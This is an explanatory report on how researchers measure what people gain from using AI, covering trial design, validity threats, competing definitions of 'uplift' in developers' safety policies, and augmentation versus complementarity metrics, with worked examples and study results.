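# Measuring how AI augments human capabilities, and why there is no common standard

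## Why a person using AI is harder to measure than an AI alone

Research on human performance with AI measures how well people do a task when they can use an AI system, and how much that differs from how well they would have done without it. The systems are mostly large language models, which write text in reply to a request, and chatbots built on them. Most published scores for these systems come from *standalone evaluations*, which score the system's output with no human user involved. The tester feeds in a fixed set of questions, counts the right answers and reports a percentage. Measuring what people gain from AI requires human participants, a comparison group and a decision about what counts as a gain. Researchers who run these experiments on AI have not yet agreed on rules for them, although medicine and economics have had such rules for decades.

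### The same questions, scored twice

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, tested AI models alone and people using them on 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used test of language models. They put each question 50 times to two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They then recruited 650 people online, who answered some questions unaided and others while chatting with one of the models. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o alone got 85% right and people alone got 41%. People with GPT-4o got 70% when they could use it from the start, and 73% when they had to try the question themselves first.

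| Questions | People alone | People with GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78% | 90–92% | 99% |
| High-school mathematics | 41% | 70–73% | 85% |
| College mathematics | 28% | 52% | 73% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 84% | 97% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 78–79% | 72% |

A *human-AI team* is one or more people working on a task with one or more AI systems. *Uplift* is the change in human performance that access to AI causes, relative to a stated comparison, and it can be zero or negative. In high-school mathematics, uplift was 29 to 32 percentage points. *Augmentation* means that the team does better than the person alone. *Complementarity* means that the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The mathematics and physics rows show augmentation without complementarity. In the moral scenarios, the team did better than both, but by margins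 that could easily be due to chance.

Even the scores in the right-hand column depend on how the model is allowed to answer. GPT-4o scored 85% when it could reason in free text before another program extracted its answer. Many public leaderboards require the model to reply with a single letter, and GPT-4o scored about 50% on the same high-school questions that way. A team score of 73% would look like clear complementarity compared with 50%.

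People with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone mostly because of what they typed. Only 34% of conversations ran the way a standalone evaluation does, with the person passing on the question nearly word for word, the model answering, and the person submitting that answer. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly all 50 times. The model had given the right answer in only 36% of them. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had left out a number or asked something slightly different. The researchers had switched off copy-and-paste, which surely made this worse. They argue that people usually have a real question in their head, not on a screen, which is fair for some uses but less so for a student with a worksheet.

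Interaction also narrowed the gap between the models. When the models answered alone, GPT-4o led Llama-3.1-8b by 25 points on average. The lead was 9 points when people went straight to the AI and 5 when they tried the question first.

GPT-4o is now an old model. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reanalyses the same data, keeping only conversations in which the model committed to an answer. People's accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with AI help across both models, but GPT-4o alone still scored higher than people working with it, 88% to 85%. That smaller gap fits the idea that unclear exchanges cause much of the loss. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers new tasks and more than 420 participants. The AI alone scored about 19 points higher than lay people, and the best way of combining the two reached 69.3%, 0.4 points above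 the AI alone. One form of help raised people's accuracy when the AI was right but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. So a team can fail to improve on the AI even when their typed exchanges are clear.

### How a trial isolates the effect of AI

An employer who compares staff who use AI with staff who do not can be misled about its effect. Suppose the keenest workers average 70 on a test, their colleagues average 50, and only the keenest workers take up AI. Even if AI does nothing, its users will outscore the others by 20 points. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a group differ systematically from those left out of it.

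A *randomised controlled trial* deals with the problem by assigning people or tasks to conditions by chance. The reasoning goes like this. Each person *i* has two possible scores on a task, Y_i(1) with AI and Y_i(0) without, and the effect of AI on that person is

Y_i(1) − Y_i(0).

Nobody can observe both, because someone who has done a task once is no longer fresh to it. But if a coin toss decides who gets AI, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, keenness included. The average effect is then just a subtraction:

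average uplift = average score with AI − average score without AI.

In a small trial, random assignment may still put more of the skilled people in one group, so researchers report a margin of error with the difference between the groups.

Researchers can randomize either tasks or people. Chang and colleagues randomly chose which questions each participant would answer alone and which with AI. The unaided questions always came first, so practice or tiredness may explain a little of the difference. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomized people in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Half of their 157 participants did a series of hacking exercises with AI tools, and half did them without.

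The *control condition* is the help the comparison group may use, such as an internet search, an older model, or no AI at all. A *baseline* is a reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. People easily mix up the two, which causes a fair amount of confusion about uplift.

The subtraction is only as reliable as its three assumptions: "with AI" means the same thing for everyone in that group, the other group goes without AI, and one participant's assignment doesn't affect another's score. These are reasonable assumptions when testing a pill, but all three are somewhat shaky when testing a chatbot.

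### What people bring into the measurement

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. They sorted the problems by the kind of validity each one threatens, using a scheme from the social sciences that separates the ways a result that looks sound can be misleading.

*Construct validity* is whether a study manipulates and measures what it claims to. Developers can undermine it by changing their models, often without notice. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study had planned around models that could run code and install tools, but the same models, under the same names, then began to refuse more requests. Over a three-month study, the interviewee said, "you're comparing apples and oranges". If a change reaches all participants at the same time, the two groups remain comparable, but the result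 describes access to a changing service rather than to a particular model. If it reaches some participants before others, the groups also become harder to compare.

That second case is a failure of *internal validity*, which concerns whether the difference between the groups comes from the AI. A more common threat to it is *contamination*, where people in the comparison group use AI despite instructions not to. In a drug trial, the comparison group probably cannot get the drug, but people told to work without AI can open it in another browser tab. Contamination generally pulls the estimate towards zero. If the true uplift is 29 points and three in ten of the comparison group use the same AI to the same effect, the trial will show about 20.

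*External validity* is the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks and times. Users differ in *AI literacy*, their skill at using AI tools and judging the output, and they get better at it. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for a complete novice, but thought the same person might well succeed after six months of learning. A trial result therefore reflects users' skill at the time of the trial and may not hold later. Another interviewee complained that readers confuse how well people use AI for a task today with how well they would use it a few years after a launch. Safety decisions usually depend on the later performance, which a trial doesn't measure.

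Unlike patients in a placebo-controlled drug trial, participants in a study of AI use know whether they have been given the AI. Those who have it may try harder, or may hand over the work and stop thinking, and those without it may feel unfairly treated. Researchers can avoid telling graders which participants had AI, but that solves only part of the problem. Whether to count these reactions as error depends on the purpose of the study. An employer who will give staff the tool openly wants the estimate to include the reactions, while a researcher making a claim about the model's own ability wants to exclude them.

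Finally, the results go out of date and are hard to update. Chang and colleagues collected 118,717 answers from the models alone, and that part can be repeated for a new model by rerunning a program. Repeating their 7,336 conversations means finding several hundred new people, because the original participants have seen the questions. One interviewee said, "It's not a static benchmark that you can just rerun." The hacking trial finished in January 2026 and was published at the end of May, with results for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The following month, Anthropic published its safety tests of Mythos 5, a much later model for which the trial provides little direct evidence.

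*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed framework for the field, adds a fourth kind of validity, *statistical conclusion validity*, which is whether the statistical evidence is strong enough to support the claim. The evidence for the 0.4-point advantage in the May 2026 study of complementarity is not strong enough, because by its own estimate the study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small.

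### What researchers who run these trials report

The interviews by Paskov and colleagues, led from the research organisation RAND, are the best account so far of how uplift studies go in practice. Many such studies stay private or are published without the method. The team found people to interview by searching the literature, adding staff of AI developers who had reported uplift studies, and asking each interviewee to suggest others. They approached 53 people and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025.

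The conversations covered 16 studies. All but one were randomised trials that compared access to a language model with a control condition. Six dealt mainly with biology or biological risk, and seven tried to assess what a malicious user could do. Nine had been published, four were under review, and the researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Only three studies had more than 1,000 participants. Most teams recruited whoever they could reach, through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

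Several of the difficulties arise in designing the study, before anyone uses a model. A study of misuse has to choose one or two routes from a huge number of possible attacks, and a null result on one route does not show whether AI would help with the others. Researchers cannot readily recruit would-be attackers, so they use students or professionals instead. Cost forces similar substitutions in harmless fields. One interviewee who studied legal work used law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Choosing the control condition is also difficult because AI is added to tools people already use, such as the autocomplete that programmers had long before chatbots.

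The results are also hard to interpret. One interviewee could not tell from the summaries that developers publish with their models what the participants had done: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Without such details, an outsider cannot compare the result with any other.

The 16 interviews by Paskov and colleagues support the claim that experienced researchers run into these problems, but they don't show how often, because the study looked for themes and did not try to estimate frequencies. Thirteen of the interviewees were men, 14 worked at institutions in the United States, and only one came from an AI company, despite repeated invitations. Interviewees were also asked to suggest others, which tends to keep a sample within one circle. But they kept naming people who were already on the list, and the later interviews raised few new themes, which suggests that the circle is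 most of the field. Because so many of the studies concerned misuse, secrecy and the use of stand-in attackers are probably more prominent in the interviews than they would be for a firm testing an assistant for its sales staff.

### What different organisations mean by uplift

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* claims that leading organisations define uplift in contradictory ways. Some of the texts it bases this on date from 2024 and 2025, and the organisations' current definitions are worded only slightly more alike.

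RAND uses the term "uplift" most broadly. Paskov and colleagues define an uplift study as one that measures how access to or use of an AI system affects human performance relative to a control group. They call the name a misnomer because some studies find no improvement. Even within one RAND trial, the word refers to three different quantities, so reporting any one of them as "the uplift" would be misleading. Aguirre and colleagues report uplift in completing an attack (18 percentage points for novices on the easiest exercise, 5 for technical participants), uplift in speed (novices who finished were 2.2 times faster), and "onboarding" uplift, which is help in getting started at all. Most of the completion estimates were not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in speed.

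The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned that trial. According to the framework, the institute's 2024 description of uplift studies was about bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, which fits the hacking trial. The institute now also measures ordinary work. Its *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot with a representative sample of the British workforce. The pilot shares the basic logic of an uplift study, but what it measures is called "productivity gains" instead of "uplift".

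Anthropic uses "uplift" mainly for dangerous help, and what it compares that help with varies between documents. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially "uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, instead covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to produce known chemical or biological weapons, without stating a comparison. Its threshold for novel weapons uses a comparison with what a team would need if it had only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, from August 2026, describes significant uplift as giving an actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", which seems to mean a comparison with everything available today.

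For OpenAI, the framework cites a 2024 text that used "uplift" to mean the improvement of one model version over another, with no human involved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is closer to the usual sense. Its lowest biological tier covers "minor uplift" to experts. The next tier doesn't use the word, but covers meaningful help to novices, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. In the section on cyberattacks, however, a model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" partly by automating whole operations. A trial of people using AI may be the wrong way to measure this, because the AI is doing the work. The wording may well change again. In August 2026, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that the company was preparing a new version of the companion document, its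 Preparedness Framework.

A new model's measured uplift depends on what it is compared with. Suppose novices manage some laboratory task 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 20% with the models of 2023, 28% with the best rival product on sale, and 30% with the new model. The uplift is 25 percentage points over the 2021 tools, 10 over the 2023 models, and 2 over the rival product. All three figures are correct, and a developer could use the first to justify strict safeguards and the last to argue that withholding the model would achieve little.

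### What a common standard could settle

A common standard can mean shared definitions, shared procedures, reference tasks or reporting rules, which need not be adopted together. Shared definitions would take the least effort. If each of the documents above had to specify whose performance changes, on what, and compared with what, most of the confusion would go away. Shared procedures would cover how to assign participants in a trial, how to keep the model version constant, and what to do about people who break the rules. Reference tasks would let two teams measure the same thing, much as MMLU does for models alone. With reporting rules, readers would at least know whether participants had a day or a week. The interviewees favoured some of each, including task libraries and conventions for choosing comparison groups.

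The demand comes from people who have to act on the results. AI developers have written uplift, or something like it, into the thresholds that decide which safeguards a model needs. Employers have to choose between tools, and a standalone evaluation can mislead them. A firm that saw a 25-point lead for GPT-4o might have paid for a difference that shrinks to 5 points when its employees use the tools. Governments want to combine evidence from many studies, but according to the framework they cannot while definitions, outcome measures and methods of analysis vary.

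Aguirre and colleagues go further and recommend that regulators require developers to report the uplift their models may provide. As "uplift" is currently used, a developer could comply by reporting any of the three figures in the laboratory example, so regulators would first have to specify which comparison to use.

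## Deciding which gain to measure

Once a study has a comparison group, someone still has to decide which scores to subtract. Let H be the score of people working without AI, A the score of the AI alone and T the score of the human-AI team. Then

augmentation = T − H

complementarity = T − max(H, A),

where max(H, A) is whichever solo score is higher. Suppose people get 70% of a set of questions right, the AI gets 80%, and people using the AI get 76%. Augmentation is +6 percentage points and complementarity is −4. A company selling the AI could advertise the +6, a critic could quote the −4, and neither would be wrong.

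The formulas give the same answer when people are better than the AI, because max(H, A) is then H. When the AI is better, they differ by its lead over people, which is 10 points here. This difference mattered less when most AI systems were weaker than the people they advised. Now that models outscore most people on many tests, the choice of formula often determines whether a study reports a gain or a loss.

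### How high a team could score

In the example, the person is wrong 30% of the time and the AI 20%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of cases, so at least one of them is right in the other 94%.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 56% | 14% |
| **Person wrong** | 24% | 6% |

A team that chose the right answer whenever either the person or the AI had it would score 94%, 14 points more than the AI alone. This is difficult because in 38% of cases only one of them is right, and the team doesn't know which. Always siding with the AI gains 24 of those 38 points and gives the AI's own score of 80%. To do better, the person has to choose correctly in more than 63% of these cases. A team that scores 76% has chosen correctly in about 53% of them, slightly more than the 50% expected from guessing, assuming it never spoils an answer both had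 right or corrects one both had wrong.

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, collect several reasons why people settle these cases badly. People misjudge their own ability relative to the AI's. Some are biased against its advice, while others follow it even when it is wrong. Explanations meant to help them judge the advice can mislead them too.

Independence is also an optimistic assumption, since a question that is hard for a person is often hard for an AI. In the worst case, the person is right only where the AI is also right, and the ceiling falls from 94% to 80%. The 2026 paper *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* proves a related limit for teams that combine two finished answers by a rule based on how confident each party is. No such team can beat its better member unless the correlation between the two members' errors is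 below a threshold. The threshold falls as the number of possible answers grows, and with 16 options it is about a quarter of what it is with two.

The theorem doesn't cover conversations that produce a new answer. Hemmer and colleagues therefore split the possible gain into two parts, using an example with 25 decisions. The AI gets 13 wrong, the person gets 15 wrong, and they share 5 of these errors. Picking the better answer each time would cut the AI's 13 errors to 5. Removing the last 5 would require an answer that neither party started with. For instance, a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that reports no tumour might compare their evidence and conclude that the tumour is benign. If the team makes 9 errors, its complementarity is 4 decisions, or 31% of the 13 it could have gained. That percentage is useful for comparing two ways of working on the same task.

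### Points, ratios and hours

Going from 5% to 10% and going from 50% to 55% are both gains of 5 points, but the ratios are 2 and 1.1. Which unit is better depends on what the reader already knows. A firm that expects 1,000 attempts at a task can use the point gain to calculate that it will get 50 more successes in either case. For a risk analyst who believes that some kind of attack now succeeds twice a year, the ratio is more useful, because it predicts 4 successes a year in one case and 2.2 in the other. The change in errors can also differ greatly from the change in successes. Going from 90% to 95% raises successes by a factor of only 1.06, but it halves the errors. Readers can calculate any of these measures if a study publishes both H and T, but not if it publishes only "a 5-point gain" or "a doubling".

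Time causes similar confusion. If AI cuts the time for a task by a fraction r, people work

1 / (1 − r)

times as fast. With 18% less time, that is 1 / 0.82, or 1.22 times as fast. To convert back from a speed-up factor s, the saving in time is 1 − 1/s.

| Change in time | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|
| 55% less | 2.2 |
| 50% less | 2.0 |
| 33% less | 1.5 |
| 18% less | 1.22 |
| 20% more | 0.83 |

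Working 50% faster cuts the time a task takes by only a third, so "50% faster" and "50% less time" are different claims. Averages of speed-up factors can also mislead. Suppose AI cuts one task from two hours to one and stretches another from one hour to two. The speed-up factors are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, yet the two tasks still take three hours in total. Comparing total times avoids the problem, as does using the geometric mean of the factors, which is 1 here. Even a correct speed-up factor describes only a fixed set of tasks. *Value uplift*, the factor by which the value of someone's work rises once they can also change which tasks they do, has to be measured separately.

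Researchers who pool many studies cannot use points or hours because each study has its own scale, so they divide the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores are spread. *Hedges' g* is this figure corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A gain of 6 points gives about 0.5 if the standard deviation is 12 points, and about 0.25 if it is 24. The same gain therefore looks bigger among people of similar ability than among people of mixed ability.

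### What earlier experiments found on average

The best-known estimate of complementarity comes from a review of experiments that mostly predate chatbots. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found 5,126 papers and kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Each paper had to report how people did alone, how the AI did alone and how they did together. That rule makes complementarity measurable, but it excludes any task that either people or the AI cannot do alone.

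Average augmentation was g = 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.74. Average complementarity, which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy, was −0.23. People generally did better with AI than without it, but worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The complementarity figure varied a great deal between kinds of experiment:

| Experiments | Complementarity (g) | 95% interval |
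|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The figure for creating content is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but it differs by a statistically significant amount from the figure for choosing between options.

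Whether the people or the AI performed better alone made the most difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same screen layout and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, 4 points below the AI alone. In classifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, 9 points above people alone. A team whose accuracy was the average of its members' would have scored below the better member in both tasks. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. This seems plausible, but they did not test it.

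The review found signs that studies showing augmentation were more likely to be published, so the augmentation average of 0.64 is probably too high. The complementarity average is biased slightly downwards. Suppose the person, the AI and the team would all score 70% in the long run, and each solo score has a standard error of 3 points. By chance, the higher of the two measured solo scores will average about 71.7%, so the team will seem to lose 1.7 points on average. This bias mostly disappears when the person or the AI is well ahead of the other, so it is unlikely to explain the large losses in experiments where the AI was stronger.

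The same group now runs an automated version of its review. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) puts augmentation at 0.53 and complementarity at −0.35, so the pattern is not limited to the older AI systems that dominated the first review. The augmentation figure draws on 1,955 effect sizes, but only 171 of them come with a score for the AI alone. For the rest, more than 90%, nobody can tell whether the team did better than the AI would have by itself. The same problem affects research on creative work, where the 2024 review gave some hope of complementarity. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pools 21 comparisons and finds that people have more creative ideas with generative AI than without it (g = 0.27, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.53). This result shows augmentation, but it doesn't show how creative the AI's own ideas would have been.

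The negative average may also partly reflect how researchers designed their experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 74 papers. The typical study had a single session with about 30 tasks and no practice, and it never told participants whether their answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with that kind of feedback. Complementarity was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider among studies in which the AI explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No study assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. Still, the review's average mostly describes people in their first hour with an unfamiliar tool who cannot find out when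 it is wrong, so it is a poor guide to how an experienced user will do.

### Two experiments from 2026 with different answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the study with the 0.4-point gain, shows how little combining human and AI answers may gain when the AI is much more accurate. Its 1,886 questions came from nine sources and ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The researchers dropped one source because the AI got 98% of it right, and used part of the rest to tune their method, which left 952 questions for the test. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted. At least three lay people answered each question, and their majority answer was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI. A program then chose between the two answers based on how confident the people and the AI were, and scored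 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the better of the two answers would have raised the score only to 78%. People got half of all questions right but only 29% of those the AI missed. If their errors had been independent, people would have been right and the AI wrong on about 15.5% of questions, and the maximum score would have been 84%. The program achieved very little of the possible gain because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The program used the AI's answer for at least 93% of questions.

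The researchers also tried helping people directly on the 122 test questions where the AI was least sure. When people saw the AI's two likeliest answers with short explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%. The gain of almost 10 points is strong augmentation, but people's lead over the AI amounts to less than one question.

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found a much larger gain in a game about managing a shop's stock. In each round, players decide how much of a product to order before they know how much customers will want. Some orders arrive late or never. The score is profit as a share of the most a player could earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over. Sixty-nine participants in a classroom each played up to three games, with a different kind of help in each.

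| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard ordering algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Person who sees the algorithm's suggestion | 0.466 |
| Language model that sees the algorithm's suggestion | 0.482 |
| Language model, with guidance from a person every four rounds | 0.464 |
| Person who sees both suggestions and the model's reasoning | 0.534 |

People who made the final decision with the language model's help beat the model alone by 0.052, or about 11%. When people only gave occasional guidance, the team scored slightly less than the model alone. The same people and model can produce a gain or a loss depending on who makes the final decision about the order.

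The people in the comparison group had the algorithm's suggestion, so the augmentation of 0.068 is the gain for a firm that already uses such software. A firm without it would need a different comparison. The complementarity figure is less affected, because unless people do better without the algorithm, the language model alone still scores higher than they do, and its score remains the baseline.

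A team average can also beat both the AI and the average person when no individual beats both the AI and their own solo score. Suppose the AI scores 80, half the people score 70 alone and the other half score 90. The weaker half copy the AI and score 80, while the stronger half ignore it and still score 90. The team average is 85, five points above both the AI and the average person, but nobody has gained from combining their judgement with the AI's. Baek and colleagues checked for this by calculating the minimum share of players who outdid both their own solo score and the language model's. Nobody played the same game both with and without the model, so they compared the full distribution of scores in each condition. The minimum share was between 30% and 60%, depending on the game.

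The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results. People and AI performed nearly equally well in the stock game, while the AI led by 19 points in the quiz. Players in the stock game could adjust an order to a quantity that neither they nor the model would have chosen alone, but the quiz program could only pick one of two finished answers. Players also saw the actual demand after every order, so they could learn when the model was going wrong. They tended to step in at the right moments, such as when the model failed to detect that an order had been lost. Because the experiments differed in all these ways at once, and the stock experiment used only three games, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

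People and AI don't seem to need nearly equal ability to do better together than either does alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4o alone answered 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone.

### Objections to complementarity

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) argues that complementarity is unfit to be the gold standard for human-AI teams, partly because researchers usually define it as all or nothing. A team passes if it beats its better member by any margin, and fails otherwise, however close it comes. A person and an AI that both perform badly can pass by doing slightly better together. If the AI is perfect, no team can pass, even if the person sensibly defers to it every time.

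Most of these objections apply to the pass mark rather than to the subtraction. Reporting T − max(H, A) with its margin of error, next to H, A and T, shows whether the gain is tiny or the performance poor. The perfect AI isn't much of a counterexample either. Complementarity cannot rise above zero when the AI is never wrong, so an employer can correctly conclude that a person adds nothing to accuracy.

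The complaint about cost is harder to answer. A team may beat the AI only because an expert spends a long time checking its work. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting that cost:

net gain = complementarity − λ × cost,

where λ (lambda) is the smallest improvement an organisation will accept for each unit of cost. Say a team makes 20 fewer errors than the AI in 1,000 cases, and the person spends three minutes on each case. That is 50 hours of work, or 0.4 errors avoided per hour. A hospital that will pay for an hour of checking if it prevents at least 0.25 errors should keep the person, and a shop that demands one error per hour should not. The result depends heavily on λ, so a claim that a team is worth its cost means little unless the organisation publishes its λ. Augmentation has exactly the same weakness, although critics have paid it less attention.

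Counting all errors equally can be misleading. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth keeping if they prevent rare but very serious mistakes, even where the AI is more accurate on average. Imagine 1,000 scans in which the AI alone misses 4 tumours and raises 100 false alarms, while the human-AI team misses 2 and raises 150. The team makes 152 errors to the AI's 104. But if a missed tumour is as bad as 50 false alarms, the AI's errors add up to 300 units of harm and the team's to 250. The remedy is to weight the errors before calculating the team's gain over the AI, and to fix the weights before seeing the results.

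Complementarity also depends on the baseline the team has to beat. That baseline depends partly on how the tester runs the AI. GPT-4o, for example, got two very different scores on the same mathematics questions when it was run in different ways. The fairest baseline is the best set-up the organisation could actually use instead of the team.

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, questions the use of averages. Suppose a person and an AI each estimate two quantities. The person is off by 0 on the first and 4 on the second, the AI by 4 and 0, and the team by 1 on both. The person and the AI each have an average error of 2, and the team's is 1, so the usual formula shows a gain of 1. But for each quantity, either the person or the AI had the exact answer, and the team didn't use it. A stricter comparison takes the smaller of the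 two errors in each case, then averages them. That average is 0 here, so the team falls short by 1.

By this standard, a team that only ever picks one of the two answers cannot show a gain. Ferrario proves this. On any given case, the chosen answer is at most as good as the better of the two, so even a team that always picks the better answer has a gain of zero. Averaging can produce a gain when the answer is a number. If a house is worth £300,000, the person says £280,000 and the AI says £330,000, the average is off by only £5,000. Averaging cannot produce a gain on yes-or-no questions. If the right answer is yes and the two parties put its probability at 70% and 90%, any compromise is below 90%, so the team would have to be more confident than either of them to show a gain.

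For questions with right and wrong answers, the stricter comparison is the same as the ceiling in the earlier examples. A score of 76% falls 18 points short of the 94% that perfect picking would give. In the 1,886-item study, 69.3% falls about 8.5 points short of 78%, the highest score the program could have reached by choosing perfectly. Ferrario regards both comparisons as legitimate and recommends the stricter one where individual errors matter, as in medical diagnosis. It shows how many avoidable errors a team is making. But it is more useful as a target for improving how people and AI work together than as a pass mark, because no hospital can know which answer is better in every case.

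### Matching the measure to the decision

| Decision | Measure |
|---|---|
| Whether to give AI to people who will go on making the decisions | T − H, where H includes the tools they already have |
| Whether to keep a person on a task the AI can do alone | T − A, less the cost of the person's time |
| Whether to use people, AI or both | T − max(H, A), with the cost of each |
| How to improve the way a team works | The distance from T to the case-by-case ceiling |

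Augmentation is the right measure where the law, or good sense, requires a person to decide. If a judge must pass the sentence, the AI cannot decide alone, so what matters is whether judges do better with its advice. An employer who is free to automate also needs to know A, the AI's solo score. Complementarity is the smaller of T − H and T − A, because it compares T with max(H, A), the higher solo score.

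A developer assessing whether a model helps novices do something dangerous should start with a different subtraction, T − H. Negative complementarity would not show that the model is safe. In the example at the start of this section, novices gain 6 points with AI, but the AI alone scores 80%, so a novice who learned to pass the question on unchanged and copy out the reply would gain 10. For any dangerous task that the AI can do alone, the safer figure is therefore max(T, A) − H.

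## Choosing tasks that people and AI do together

H, A and T are scores on particular tasks, and a different set of tasks can shrink a gain or turn it into a loss. Researchers mostly choose between the participants' own work, realistic assignments that are the same for everyone, and short test questions.

Participants' own work is the most realistic choice. Some trials with software developers take tasks already on the developers' lists and randomly choose which ones AI may help with. But the results are hard to compare because one developer's tasks are harder than another's, there is no answer key, and nobody can repeat the study once the tasks are finished. Short test questions are easier to compare. A program can mark them, and, as Chang and colleagues point out, OpenAI, Google and Meta all publish MMLU scores for their models, so a team's score can be compared with the models' scores.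 But very few jobs consist of choosing between four options. Fixed realistic assignments are a compromise. Everyone gets the same case, but people have to write it and grade the answers.

Automated grading is cheaper, but it can miss many flaws. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI systems, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work alone on real software issues. Its code passed the maintainers' automated tests on 38% of the issues (±19 percentage points). When METR reviewed some of this work by hand, none of it was good enough to use without changes. In a trial where people work with AI, fixing such code would be part of the person's contribution, but the automated tests would not measure it.

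### Tasks the AI can finish alone

GPT-4o alone answered 99% of the elementary mathematics questions correctly, so a person working with it could add at most 1 percentage point. People can do little better on such questions than give them to the model and copy its answers, so the study can't be used to distinguish careful collaborators from people who copy without reading.

Uplift can be large even when people contribute nothing. Suppose an AI gets 98% of some questions right and everyone copies its answers. People who would have scored 60% alone show an uplift of 38 points, and people who would have scored 90% show an uplift of 8. The difference between the two groups comes entirely from H, their scores without AI.

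To avoid tasks that the AI can do alone, researchers can run it by itself on every candidate task several times and drop the ones it nearly always gets right. But keeping only the tasks that the AI fails will make people look indispensable, so researchers need to report how many tasks they dropped and why. Hard tasks also need answers that someone can check. Researchers can choose questions that specialists can answer but that neither the participants nor the AI can answer reliably alone, and use the specialists' answers as the key.

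### Consultants with GPT-4

The best-known experiment with realistic assignments, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), dates from 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model available. It involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. Senior staff there designed tasks that resembled the consultants' daily work, and good results could count towards a bonus. Everyone first did a similar task without AI. The consultants were then randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts.

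In one study, 385 people had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. They completed 18 smaller tasks, such as proposing ten ideas and drafting a press release, and three people graded each answer. The other 373 participants had to use a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed the answer. The researchers tested and revised both assignments several times, until GPT-4 produced good work on the shoe from simple prompts and got the brand case wrong.

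| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand: coherence (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

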